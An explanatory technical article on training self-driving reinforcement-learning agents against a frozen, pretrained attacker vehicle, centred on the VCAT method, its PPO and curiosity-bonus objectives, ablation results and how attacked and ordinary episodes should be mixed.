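# Training self-driving agents against a pretrained attacker vehicle, and the evidence that it reduces crashes

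## What does it mean to train a driving agent against an attacker?

Adversarial training prepares a self-driving car's software for danger by having it practise, in simulation, among vehicles that have learned to make it crash. This software, called the *driving agent*, is usually a neural network that takes in the traffic around the car and outputs driving commands. Engineers first train the agent in ordinary simulated traffic. They then train a second program, the *attacker*, which drives a nearby vehicle and earns reward when the agent, now called the *victim*, does badly. Once the attacker is good at this, they stop training it and train the victim again against it. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024), short for "vulnerability-aware and curiosity-driven adversarial training", is a version of this method developed at Beihang University in Beijing.

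### Learning to drive by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of things such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and chooses an *action*, such as braking or changing lane. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and returns a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave their car 100 points for completing a lane change and subtracted 50 for a collision. At all other steps, the reward was a tenth of the car's speed, to encourage it to keep moving.

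The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the policy collects as much reward as possible over an *episode*, which is one drive from its start to arrival, crash or time limit. Later rewards count for less than early ones. In the standard formula, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey of the field, the total (the *return*) is

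G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.95, a crash 20 steps ahead weighs about 36% as much as a crash now, so a low discount factor makes for short-sighted driving.

The *value function* V(s) is the average return the agent would get if it started in state s and followed its current policy. A state in which a truck blocks the lane has a low value even before the agent receives a penalty. The victim's value function is useful to an attacker because a falling value shows that a situation is getting worse before any crash occurs.

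Cai and colleagues train both attacker and victim with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm from OpenAI. In each round of PPO, the current policy first drives for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the simulator at once. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each action, which is how much better or worse its outcome was than the value function predicted. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. These updates can go too far because the batch of experience was collected with the old policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy destructively. They therefore limited the incentive to change an action's probability. At a typical setting, the training objective stops rewarding increases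 in the probability of a positive-advantage action once it passes 1.2 times its old value, and decreases in that of a negative-advantage action once it falls below 0.8 times its old value. This lets PPO make several passes over each batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it averaged −0.39. The limit applies to each round separately, so the policy can still change a lot over many rounds.

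### Why ordinary traffic teaches little about rare dangers

An agent that learns from its mistakes has to make some, but serious mistakes are so rare on ordinary roads that it would have to drive a very long way between them. Chen and colleagues cite federal figures showing that American drivers in 2018 had one police-reported crash per 480,000 miles and one fatal crash per 96 million. Crashes are more frequent on city streets. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km (about 15,400 miles) in San Francisco.

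More driving does not easily make up for this. Training improves a neural network by estimating, from a batch of samples, which direction to adjust each parameter. Suppose that one sample in a million comes from a dangerous moment and that the rest carry no information about how to survive one. The ordinary samples cancel out on average, but they add noise to any finite batch. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the ordinary samples were left out. The proof assumes that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the moment was dangerous, which they consider roughly true at the start of training. The problem also gets worse as the car becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

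Liu and Feng's 2022 version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, points out that the agent needs near-misses that it escaped as well as crashes, since it can only learn what to change by comparing penalties with rewards. The most useful training traffic therefore makes a crash likely but lets a good reaction prevent it. Such a situation is usually called a *safety-critical scenario*.

A learned attacker is one of several ways to produce these scenarios in quantity. To test autonomous vehicles, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, let simulated background traffic behave naturally most of the time but trained selected vehicles to make a hostile move at selected moments. They tracked how probable each move was in real traffic so that they could estimate the natural accident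 rate from far fewer miles. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, instead used self-play, in which copies of one agent drive among each other, to train agents that drive from camera images. They reported that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that hardly ever appear in records of human driving. In one photorealistic simulator, their agents did as well as or slightly better than agents trained on human driving. Cars in self-play are only trying to reach their destinations, whereas an attacker is rewarded when the victim crashes, so the danger it creates is concentrated on the victim's own weak points. However, the victim then trains in more hostile traffic than it will have to drive in.

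### A lane-change policy among hostile cars

A 2020 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University shows how large those weak points can be. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving introduced in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). The car under test had to move one lane to the left within 300 metres and 30 seconds. One vehicle was ahead of it in its own lane, and two were in the target lane with a gap between them. The team used recordings of real traffic in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to guide the starting distances.

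The test covered two controllers. One followed a hand-written rule and changed lanes only when the gaps were large enough. The other used reinforcement learning to decide when to start a lane change, while conventional software handled the path and steering. In natural traffic, both succeeded more than 99% of the time, with the learned controller at 99.2%.

Chen and colleagues then trained 100 sets of adversaries against each controller. The three surrounding vehicles acted as one agent, could only speed up or slow down, and earned the negative of the tested car's reward, minus a penalty for breaking traffic rules. The learned controller crashed in 90.6% of runs against these adversaries. The rule-based controller avoided crashing in most runs but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, because the vehicles in front learned to block it.

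Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controller's collapse to the adversaries driving it into situations it had never met in training, where it was sometimes too aggressive and sometimes stopped even though it had room to move. That explanation fits the data. The 90.6% *crash rate* is the share of test episodes that ended in a collision when the surrounding vehicles had been trained to defeat this one controller, so it doesn't estimate how often the controller would crash on a road. The rate also depends on how heavily the adversaries are penalized for breaking traffic rules. When Chen and colleagues cut the weight of that penalty from 1 to 0.1, crashes became more frequent, and the vehicle behind the tested car learned to accelerate suddenly into it, a collision that would have been the rear vehicle's fault.

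Chen and colleagues used their adversaries only to find weaknesses in the driving policy and left improving it to future work.

### The game between victim and attacker

Putting the adversaries to work as trainers requires a description of two agents that act on each other. The usual one is a *two-player Markov game*. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write it as

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν))

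where α stands for the attacker and ν for the victim. S is the set of states, and A_α and A_ν are the actions open to each player. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and R_α and R_ν are their rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions, not on the history before them. Each player tries to maximise its own discounted return.

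Such a game is hard to learn because each player's environment changes as the other learns. For example, if the victim brakes 70% of the time in a certain state and swerves the other 30%, and cutting in causes a crash only when the victim swerves, then cutting in works 30% of the time. If the victim is also learning, that figure may be 10% an hour later, and what the attacker has learned about that state is out of date.

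*Freezing* the victim, which means holding its parameters fixed, removes the problem. The 30% becomes a constant, a fact about the road like the grip of the tyres, and the victim's behaviour can disappear into the transition function:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(·|s)

The victim's fixed behavior becomes part of the attacker's reward function in the same way. The problem then has one set of actions and one reward, which makes it a *Markov decision process*, the ordinary one-player problem that PPO and similar algorithms are built to solve. The attacker can learn how the victim reacts by driving near it, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues add that a frozen victim is realistic, since makers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then leave it unchanged. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning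 for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the same reduction to driving agents with fixed weights.

Nothing in the argument depends on which player is frozen. As *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) notes, fixing either player's policy leaves the other with a standard reinforcement learning task. Training can therefore proceed in two phases, each of them an ordinary learning problem. In VCAT they run as follows, starting from a victim that has already learned to drive in ordinary traffic:

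1. **Attack phase.** The victim is frozen. The attacker drives a traffic vehicle and learns to lower the victim's expected return, helped in VCAT by an estimate of the victim's value function and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.
2. **Defence phase.** The attacker is frozen and starts each episode near the victim. The victim's parameters are free to change again, and it learns to raise its own expected return at the attacker's expense.

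A single attacking vehicle is a reasonable place to start. Feng and colleagues cite 2018 US records in which about 91.5% of fatal crash injuries involved only one or two vehicles.

In a *zero-sum* game such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Traffic is different because two cars on a road share an interest in not colliding. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker rewarded only for the victim's failure may ram it, so they added the penalty for breaking traffic rules. Cai and colleagues also relax the zero-sum assumption, citing the complexity of traffic interactions. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games between simulated robots, reasoning that in a cooperative activity such as driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable, meaning that some attacks may succeed however well the victim drives.

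### Attackers that drive and attackers that alter sensor readings

In this field, "adversarial attack" can also mean corrupting what the victim perceives, for instance by adding faint noise to a camera image, without changing the traffic. Research on these attacks is extensive. Early studies used them against agents playing Atari video games, and *STA* (2026) is a recent example for driving agents that combine several kinds of sensor.

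An attacking vehicle has no such access. Gleave and colleagues observe that other road users can change what a car's camera sees only by moving, so they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. A driving agent resists noise by driving the same way despite small changes in its input, but to resist a hostile driver it has to notice a real change in the traffic and drive differently.

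The boundary is less sharp than it looks, because an opponent's movements can confuse a victim as well as obstruct it. In one of Gleave and colleagues' games, a simulated humanoid had to stop another from running past. The trained attacker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, without ever standing up. It lay in postures that disrupted the runner's policy. When the experimenters hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. A victim car may also crash either because the attacker left it no room or because the attacker drives in an unfamiliar way, and the victim clearly has something to learn only in the second case.

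All this training takes place in simulators, and the choice of simulator limits what an attacker can do. Cai and colleagues used highway-env, a lightweight simulator whose cars follow a simple model of motion. It has ten driving tasks, including an intersection without traffic lights, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. CARLA needs more computing power but is more realistic, with rendered cities, weather, pedestrians, and simulated cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator of the same name that gives up photographic realism for speed but keeps realistic vehicle physics. It can build unlimited road layouts from standard blocks or from recordings of real traffic.

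## How is the attacker trained before it is frozen?

In VCAT's attack phase, Cai and colleagues place the frozen victim at a junction with one other vehicle, which the attacker controls. They use three junctions: a crossing without traffic lights, a right turn at lights and a left turn at lights. The attacker learns with PPO from a sparse reward, which is zero at most steps. Cai, Cui and colleagues define this reward as an indicator function in their revised conference paper of June 2025, *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*. The attacker receives a fixed amount when a certain event happens, presumably a crash, and nothing otherwise.

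The attacker therefore faces the same difficulty as a driving agent in ordinary traffic. A vehicle moving at random at these junctions caused a crash in only 1% to 2% of episodes, so an untrained attacker has few successes to learn from. VCAT addresses this with the value estimate and the bonus for unfamiliar situations. *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) had already combined the two to train attackers for simulated robot games and StarCraft II. Cai and colleagues applied this method to driving with few changes.

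### The attacker's objective

The attacker tries to widen the gap between its own prospects and the victim's. It adjusts its parameters θ_α to maximise

(1) J(θ_α) = V_α(s) − V_ν(s)

where V_α and V_ν are the value functions of attacker and victim. Because the victim's policy is fixed, both values change only when the attacker drives differently.

The formula comes from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Earlier attackers maximised only their own reward. In StarCraft II, players also earn rewards during the game, for example by gathering resources, and an attacker can collect these rewards without doing its opponent much harm. Guo and colleagues' attacker won 98% of games there, compared with 31% for the earlier kind. They acknowledge that the two methods are equivalent in a strictly zero-sum game.

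At a junction, the second term rewards the attacker for stopping in the victim's path as well as for causing a crash, because keeping the victim from its destination also lowers V_ν. The formula has no term for whether the victim could have avoided a crash.

### Estimating the victim's value

VCAT treats the victim as a black box, so the attacker cannot read V_ν from the victim's network. Cai and colleagues instead train a *surrogate*, a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, to estimate it. The surrogate learns by *temporal difference*: training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With w for the surrogate's parameters, the quantity to minimise is

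(2) [V_w(s_t) − (r̂_ν(s_t, a_t) + γ E[V_w(s_{t+1})])]²

where a_t contains the actions of both vehicles and E is the average over possible next states. Suppose that the surrogate values one state at 10 and the next, with the attacker closing in, at 4. If no reward arrives in between and γ is 0.95, as in VCAT, the first estimate should have been 3.8, and training lowers it towards that figure. Over many episodes, the penalty for a crash spreads back in this way to the states that led up to it.

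The hat on r̂_ν marks it as a guess at the victim's reward:

(3) r̂_ν = λ₁ r_target − λ₂ r_acc − λ₃ r_collision

The first term rewards the victim for reaching its goal, the second penalizes it for acceleration and the third penalizes it for a collision. The λs are weights, but the paper's table of settings doesn't give their values. Guo and colleagues and Gong and colleagues had given their attackers the victim's true rewards, since the rules of a game are usually public. Guessing the rewards instead makes the method usable on victims whose reward is secret, but introduces some error. For instance, the tested car in Chen and colleagues' lane-change experiment earned reward for speed. Equation 3 has no speed term, so the surrogate would undervalue an attack that only slowed that car down.

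Cai and colleagues use the same symbol, θ_υ, for the parameters of the victim's frozen policy and those of the surrogate, which is still learning. This can mislead readers because their version of equation 2, taken literally, would retrain the victim during the attack phase.

### A bonus for unfamiliar states

The surrogate can identify a state as dangerous only after it or similar states have led to crashes. VCAT uses *random network distillation* (RND) to bring the attacker to such states in the first place. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND for video games in which rewards are rare.

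RND uses two networks that receive the same input. The *target network* has random parameters that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given input. The *predictor network* learns to reproduce that output on the states the agent visits. Its error is small on inputs that resemble its training data and large on others, so it can be used to measure novelty. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data grew.

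Earlier curiosity methods often trained a network to predict the next state, which fails when the next state is partly random. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching static on a television, because the next frame is unpredictable. RND avoids this because the target always gives the same output for a given state. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for its distant rewards, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best earlier methods that had neither expert demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state found about half.

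Burda and colleagues fed the networks the game screen. VCAT follows Gong and colleagues in feeding them φ(s), the output of the surrogate's last hidden layer. With g for the target and ĝ for the predictor, the bonus is

(4) r_ins = ‖ĝ(φ(s_t)) − g(φ(s_t))‖²

Gong and colleagues reason that this layer holds the information needed to estimate the victim's value. A state that looks new in this layer is more likely to matter to the victim than one that differs from earlier states only in, say, the exact position of a distant car.

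The bonus measures how new a state is to the predictor, which is trained only on the attacker's training episodes. Both teams describe the bonus as leading the attacker to states that the victim does not know, but the victim may have met some of those states many times in its earlier training. The hidden layer also changes while the surrogate learns, so a familiar state can look new again for a while.

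RND also has known weaknesses. Burda and colleagues say that rescaling the inputs is crucial because a frozen target cannot adapt to their scale, but neither VCAT paper mentions doing this. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and the bonus disappears over time as the predictor improves. Some fading is useful, because an attacker should eventually stop exploring and cause crashes. But the rate depends on how the predictor is trained, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes, so engineers cannot easily set it in advance. Later attackers have used other bonuses. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes four, including one for visiting states evenly and one for departing from the attacker's past policies.

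### Combining the terms

In each round, the attacker drives a set of episodes against the frozen victim. The algorithm then computes the curiosity bonus at every step, followed by three advantages, each of the form

A = r + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The algorithm computes three advantages, one from the attacker's own reward, one from the victim's estimated reward and one from the curiosity bonus. Each has its own value network. After updating the attacker's policy, the algorithm updates the three value networks and the predictor. The VCAT papers print the victim's reward instead of the bonus in the line for the curiosity advantage. This is probably a misprint, since the corresponding line in Gong and colleagues has the bonus.

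The policy update maximises the average over the recorded steps of

(5) min(ρA_α, clip(ρ)A_α) − min(ρA_ν, clip(ρ)A_ν)

ρ is the new probability of the attacker's action divided by the old one, and clip(ρ) is ρ kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A_ν is the victim's advantage. A_α is the attacker's own advantage plus λ times the curiosity advantage, with λ = 0.2.

The first half of equation 5 is ordinary PPO. Schulman and colleagues chose the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms to make the objective pessimistic. It leaves out changes in the ratio that would improve the result beyond the limit, but includes changes that would worsen it. The minus sign in front of the second half reverses this. For an action that hurts the victim (A_ν = −1), with ε at the usual 0.2, the table compares the second half of equation 5 with what PPO would give if the harm entered as an ordinary advantage of +1.

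| Ratio ρ | Ordinary PPO | Second half of equation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Ordinary PPO stops rewarding increases in the action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes 1.2, but the subtracted term keeps rewarding them without limit. If an update mistakenly makes the action less likely, ordinary PPO raises its probability again, but the subtracted term is flat below a ratio of 0.8, so it provides no gradient to correct the mistake.

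The two halves partly offset each other. If the game were zero-sum, so that A_ν = −A_α, equation 5 would reduce to ρA_α + clip(ρ)A_α, the unclipped objective plus the clipped one. Beyond the clipping limit, the incentive to keep changing the policy would halve instead of dropping to zero.

The problem goes back to Guo and colleagues. Their proof that the gap in equation 1 never shrinks combines a lower bound on the attacker's value with an upper bound on the victim's. When they replaced these bounds with PPO's clipping, they took the minimum in both places, although the victim's term needs the maximum. Gong and colleagues kept that form, as did Cai and colleagues after them. Gong and colleagues also argue that the curiosity bonus can do no harm because PPO guarantees small updates, but equation 5 weakens this argument. The objective can still work in practice because the learning rate and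 the number of passes over each batch also limit the updates. Guo and colleagues won most of their games with it, and their results generally varied less than those of the earlier attack.

VCAT loosens the restraint further by setting ε to 0.9, so the limits on the ratio are 0.1 and 1.9. An action that the attacker chose 30% of the time can rise to 57% or fall to 3% in one round before even the clipped term stops rewarding the change, compared with 36% and 24% when ε is 0.2. In Schulman and colleagues' comparison on simulated robots, the average score was 0.82 at 0.2 but 0.70 at 0.3, the highest value they tested. The conference version of VCAT lists 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 as the candidates, so the search did not include the usual range. An attacker trained this way can change its behavior abruptly, which may help it escape a poor strategy but can also make it lose a good one.

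Training ends when the attacker's policy meets a preset criterion for convergence, which Cai and colleagues do not specify. They then freeze the attacker.

### The rival attackers

Cai and colleagues compared their attacker with seven others, all with equally sparse rewards:

- Random control, or MC for Monte Carlo, learns nothing. In the 2024 preprint it randomises the attacker's starting state, and in the conference version it randomises the attacker's control throughout the episode.
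- Learning-to-Collide (LC) trains a generator of dangerous scenarios with REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm.
- Normalizing flow (NF) uses a network that turns simple random numbers into scenarios meant to be both natural and dangerous.
- Plain PPO is VCAT's own learning algorithm without the surrogate or the curiosity bonus.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a single action for each state, guided by a second network that scores actions.
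- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds another scoring network to curb DDPG's tendency to overrate actions.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) earns extra reward for keeping its actions varied.

At the right turn, TD3 and DDPG caused slightly more crashes than VCAT's attacker, but DDPG failed to learn an effective attack at the other two junctions. Cai and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that it works at all three.

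They also argue that VCAT's attacker finds a wider range of weaknesses. Early in training, its crash rate dips before it climbs, which they take as a sign of exploration. They also plotted the victim's actions using t-SNE, a technique for displaying data with many dimensions on a two-dimensional map. The actions provoked by VCAT's attacker covered more of the map than those provoked by its rivals. This evidence is suggestive at best, because t-SNE distorts distances and the area covered has no fixed meaning.

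### What each component contributes

An *ablation* removes parts of a method to see how much each one matters. Cai and colleagues measured how often four attackers made the undefended victim crash:

| Attacker | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC | 1.2 ± 0.2% | 1.0 ± 0.1% | 1.9 ± 0.4% |
| PPO | 21.6 ± 2.9% | 7.3 ± 1.4% | 2.2 ± 0.3% |
| PPO with surrogate | 22.2 ± 2.4% | 7.2 ± 1.7% | 3.5 ± 0.3% |
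| PPO with surrogate and curiosity | 83.4 ± 6.4% | 23.8 ± 3.2% | 46.0 ± 4.7% |

The surrogate alone changed the crash rate by −0.1 to +1.3 percentage points. Adding curiosity raised it by a further 61.2 points at the crossing, 16.6 at the right turn and 42.5 at the left turn.

Cai and colleagues give two reasons why the surrogate achieved so little by itself. Its guessed reward contains errors, and without exploration the surrogate only changes the weight of states that the attacker already visits. In the left turn, for example, plain PPO caused hardly more crashes than random driving, so the surrogate had few crashes to learn from.

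Another possible explanation lies in the rewards. If the attacker is rewarded when the victim crashes, and equation 3 penalizes the victim for the same crash, then V_α rises mostly when V_ν falls, so subtracting V_ν mostly repeats a signal the attacker already has. This is close to the zero-sum case, in which Guo and colleagues' objective has no advantage over plain PPO.

The ablation does not include an attacker with curiosity but no surrogate, whose RND would receive the raw state. The large jump in the last row could therefore come from curiosity alone or from curiosity guided by the surrogate's hidden layer.

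### Evidence from robot games

Gong and colleagues did run a version of that missing test. They fed RND the raw observations in one set of attackers and the surrogate's hidden layer in another, and compared both with Guo and colleagues' attack, which has no curiosity bonus. Three of their six games show the range of results:

| Attacker's winning rate | No curiosity | Curiosity from raw observations | Curiosity from hidden layer |
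|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker stops a runner | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Across the five robot games, using the surrogate's hidden layer instead of raw observations added an average of 5.8 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came from the race. The surrogate can therefore be useful as a source of features for curiosity, even if its value estimate adds little to the objective. It is unclear whether this holds at a road junction, because a scene with two cars has far fewer variables than a robot with many joints, so the surrogate has less to filter out. Gong and colleagues also knew the victim's true reward, so their surrogate learned from better information than VCAT's.

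They then retrained each victim against its frozen attacker, as VCAT does in its defence phase. The runner's share of games won or drawn against the attacker rose from 18% to 76%, and the StarCraft victim's rose from 3% to 76%. In the race, the victim's share rose only from 70% to 72%. Against ordinary opponents, the retrained runner's share fell from 55% to 37%, while the StarCraft victim's rose from 68% to 94%.

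## What happens in the defence phase?

In the defence phase, the victim trains again with the frozen attacker as part of its traffic. Cai and colleagues describe this phase in a few sentences and give pseudocode only for the attack phase, but most of the missing steps are standard in PPO.

### One run, step by step

1. The engineers load the parameters that the attacker had when its training converged, and freeze them.
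2. They load the victim's parameters and let them change again.
3. The simulator puts both cars at a junction, each with a starting position, a speed and a route.
4. At every time step, both networks receive the state and choose an action, and the simulator moves both cars. The program records the victim's states, actions and rewards. It doesn't need the attacker's, because the attacker has stopped learning.
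5. When the cars crash, the victim arrives or time runs out, the simulator places the cars again and a new episode begins.
6. Once the program has recorded enough steps, PPO updates the victim's policy and value network and discards the batch.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the victim stops improving.

The frozen attacker still reacts to the victim, because its policy turns every new state into an action. If the victim brakes early, the attacker may slow down too and cut in later. Some other methods fix the attacking car's path before the episode starts. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) generates a path from the victim's most recent drives, and the attacking car then follows it.

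Once frozen, the attacker can either sample its actions from the probabilities its PPO policy gives or always take the most probable one. Cai and colleagues do not say which they chose. If the attacker always takes the most probable action and both cars always start from the same place, the victim faces almost the same attack every time.

The victim's odds of avoiding a crash at the start of this phase differ widely between the three junctions. If it kept crashing at the rates seen at the end of the attack phase, its first hundred episodes at the crossing without lights would include about 17 escapes to compare with its crashes. At the right turn, there would be about 76.

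### The victim's objective

Cai and colleagues obtain the victim's objective by reversing equation 1. The victim adjusts its parameters θ_ν to minimise

(6) J(θ_ν) = V_α(s) − V_ν(s)

V_α and V_ν are again the attacker's and victim's values, but they now change only when the victim drives differently. The victim lowers J by raising V_ν or lowering V_α.

The victim cannot change the attacker's parameters, but its own driving affects which states the two cars reach. Suppose the attacker earns 1 for a crash and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.95. If 80% of episodes end in a crash after 20 steps, V_α at the start is about 0.29. If the victim learns to brake earlier and only 10% of episodes end that way, V_α drops to about 0.04. The attacker's policy is the same in both cases, but in the second the attacker rarely reaches the states where its attack works.

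Because of discounting, Equation 6 gives the victim some credit for delaying a crash that it fails to prevent. For example, if the victim still crashes in 80% of episodes but delays the crash to step 40, V_α falls to about 0.10.

The first term may add little that the victim's own reward doesn't already contain. Suppose the attacker's only reward is k for a crash, the victim loses c for the same crash, and both use the same discount factor. Minimising equation 6 is then the same as training the victim on its own reward with the collision penalty raised from c to c + k. This gives crashes more weight relative to speed and arrival, but gives the victim no further information about the attacker.

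Cai and colleagues also do not say how V_α enters the victim's PPO update. They could subtract the attacker's advantage from the victim's, mirroring equation 5, but this would have the same clipping problem. It would also require a fresh estimate of V_α, because the attacker's value network was trained against the old victim and becomes outdated as the victim changes. The simpler option is to run ordinary PPO on the victim's own reward and treat the attacker as a hazard on the road.

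Two similar studies used a simpler method. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024) resumed training the victim with its original reward. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan retrained two victims, each to maximise its own return.

### Where the attacker starts

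The experiments in the VCAT preprint use only one attacker, whose route meets the victim's at the junction, although the abstract's description of the attacker as "positioned around the victim" could suggest several cars. Cai and colleagues give no starting distances or speeds. Their random baseline draws the attacker's starting state from a limited area, but they do not say whether the trained attacker starts from the same area.

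The other two studies describe their placement in more detail:

| | VCAT | Doreste and colleagues | Sharif and Marijan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Three junctions | Two-lane highway | T-junction |
| Victims | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacker's starting place | Near the victim | Ahead of the victim, in a random lane | About 27 m from one victim and 29 m from the other |
| Starting speeds | Not given | Random, 20–30 m/s | Not given |

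Doreste and colleagues always put the attacker in front of the victim and end the episode as soon as the victim overtakes it. This stops the attacker from learning to ram the victim from behind, which the victim could not avoid. As a result, the victim never practises against a car coming from behind or from a side road.

The rule about overtaking also affects the victim's incentives. The victim's reward at each step is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Driving in the right-hand lane earns 1 at top speed and about 0.73 at minimum speed. An episode lasts at most thirty steps, so driving there slowly throughout earns about 22 points before discounting. Crashing or overtaking after three steps earns fewer than 3, because either one ends the episode. The victim therefore does better by staying behind the attacker and driving slowly, and the retrained victims did learn to drop to minimum speed.

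Sharif and Marijan list a single starting point for each car, and the distances in the table follow from those coordinates. They trained the attacker against one victim and then used it against both victims. The two victims retrained at the same time, so each one's environment kept changing as the other learned, even though the attacker was frozen. VCAT's victim, by contrast, has a stable one-player problem.

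### Distance, angle and speed

Starting positions matter because the victim learns only when different actions lead to different results. A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 8.3 m to stop. If the attacker blocks the lane 6 m ahead, the victim crashes however hard it brakes. If the attacker blocks it 40 m ahead, the victim can hesitate for three seconds and still stop in time. At 12 m, the victim avoids the crash only if it brakes within about 0.4 seconds, so braking promptly and braking late lead to different results.

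When every action ends in a crash, the return is a large penalty whatever the victim does. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that this removes the useful learning signal and pushes the policy towards excessive caution.

The useful range of attack distances depends on the victim's speed. At 20 m/s, the same car needs about 33 m to stop, so the victim learns nothing about braking from an attack at 12 m, although it could learn good braking from that attack at the lower speed. It could still avoid a crash by steering, if the road leaves room and its policy controls steering.

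The angle of approach determines which manoeuvres help. When the attacker comes from a side road, the victim can either stop before the crossing point or get through it first. When the attacker is ahead in the same lane, the victim has to slow down or change lanes. Braking makes things worse when the attacker is approaching quickly from behind. A victim that has trained only against attackers in front may therefore learn to brake at any sign of danger, even when the attacker is behind it.

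At a crossing, a collision also depends on timing. Suppose two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, approach at right angles at 10 m/s. Each blocks the other's path for 0.7 seconds. If neither reacts, they collide only if they arrive within 0.7 seconds of each other, so their starting distances can differ by at most 7 m. Varying these distances forces the attacker to adjust its speed and exposes the victim to many versions of the same danger. With fixed starting points, the victim may learn a single manoeuvre that fails when the attacker starts 10 m further back.

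Doreste and colleagues give the initial gap between the cars as 0.5 to 2 m, but it was probably larger. A victim travelling at 30 m/s behind an attacker at 20 m/s would close a 2 m gap in 0.2 seconds. This victim chooses an action only once per second, yet the retrained victims avoided every crash in testing. The figures may be multiples of a standard gap instead of metres.

### Mixing attacked and ordinary episodes

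If every training episode contains an attacker, the victim learns to expect one. Engineers can prevent this by including ordinary episodes. In one sentence that appears in the conference version of VCAT but not in the preprint, Cai and colleagues say they put attackers into regular scenarios based on the proportion of safety-critical scenarios in natural driving, but they do not give that proportion.

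The proportion matters a great deal. Suppose that policy A crashes in 1% of ordinary episodes and 80% of attacked ones, while policy B crashes in 3% and 10%. If p is the share of episodes that contain an attack, the overall crash rates are

A: 0.01(1 − p) + 0.80p = 0.01 + 0.79p

B: 0.03(1 − p) + 0.10p = 0.03 + 0.07p

A and B have the same number of crashes overall when 0.72p = 0.02, which gives p ≈ 2.8%. A has fewer below that share, and B has fewer above it.

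| Share of episodes attacked | Policy A crashes | Policy B crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 6.5% |

The break-even share is the loss from the defence in ordinary traffic divided by the sum of that loss and the gain under attack. Here it is 2 percentage points divided by 72, or about 2.8%.

Reinforcement learning raises the average return over the episodes it trains on, so the mix of episodes determines which policy it favours. If the return depends only on crashes, training with attacks in half the episodes favours policy B. But if the deployed car meets such an attacker in only one drive in 10,000, B will crash about three times as often as policy A.

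This makes the sentence in the VCAT paper puzzling. Cai and colleagues use random control to stand in for natural driving, and it caused crashes in 1% to 2% of episodes. If they set the share of attacked episodes at that level, the victim would meet the attacker in only 10 to 20 of every 1,000 episodes. In the example, that is too few for B to win, so the defence phase would favour the policy that an attacker can easily defeat.

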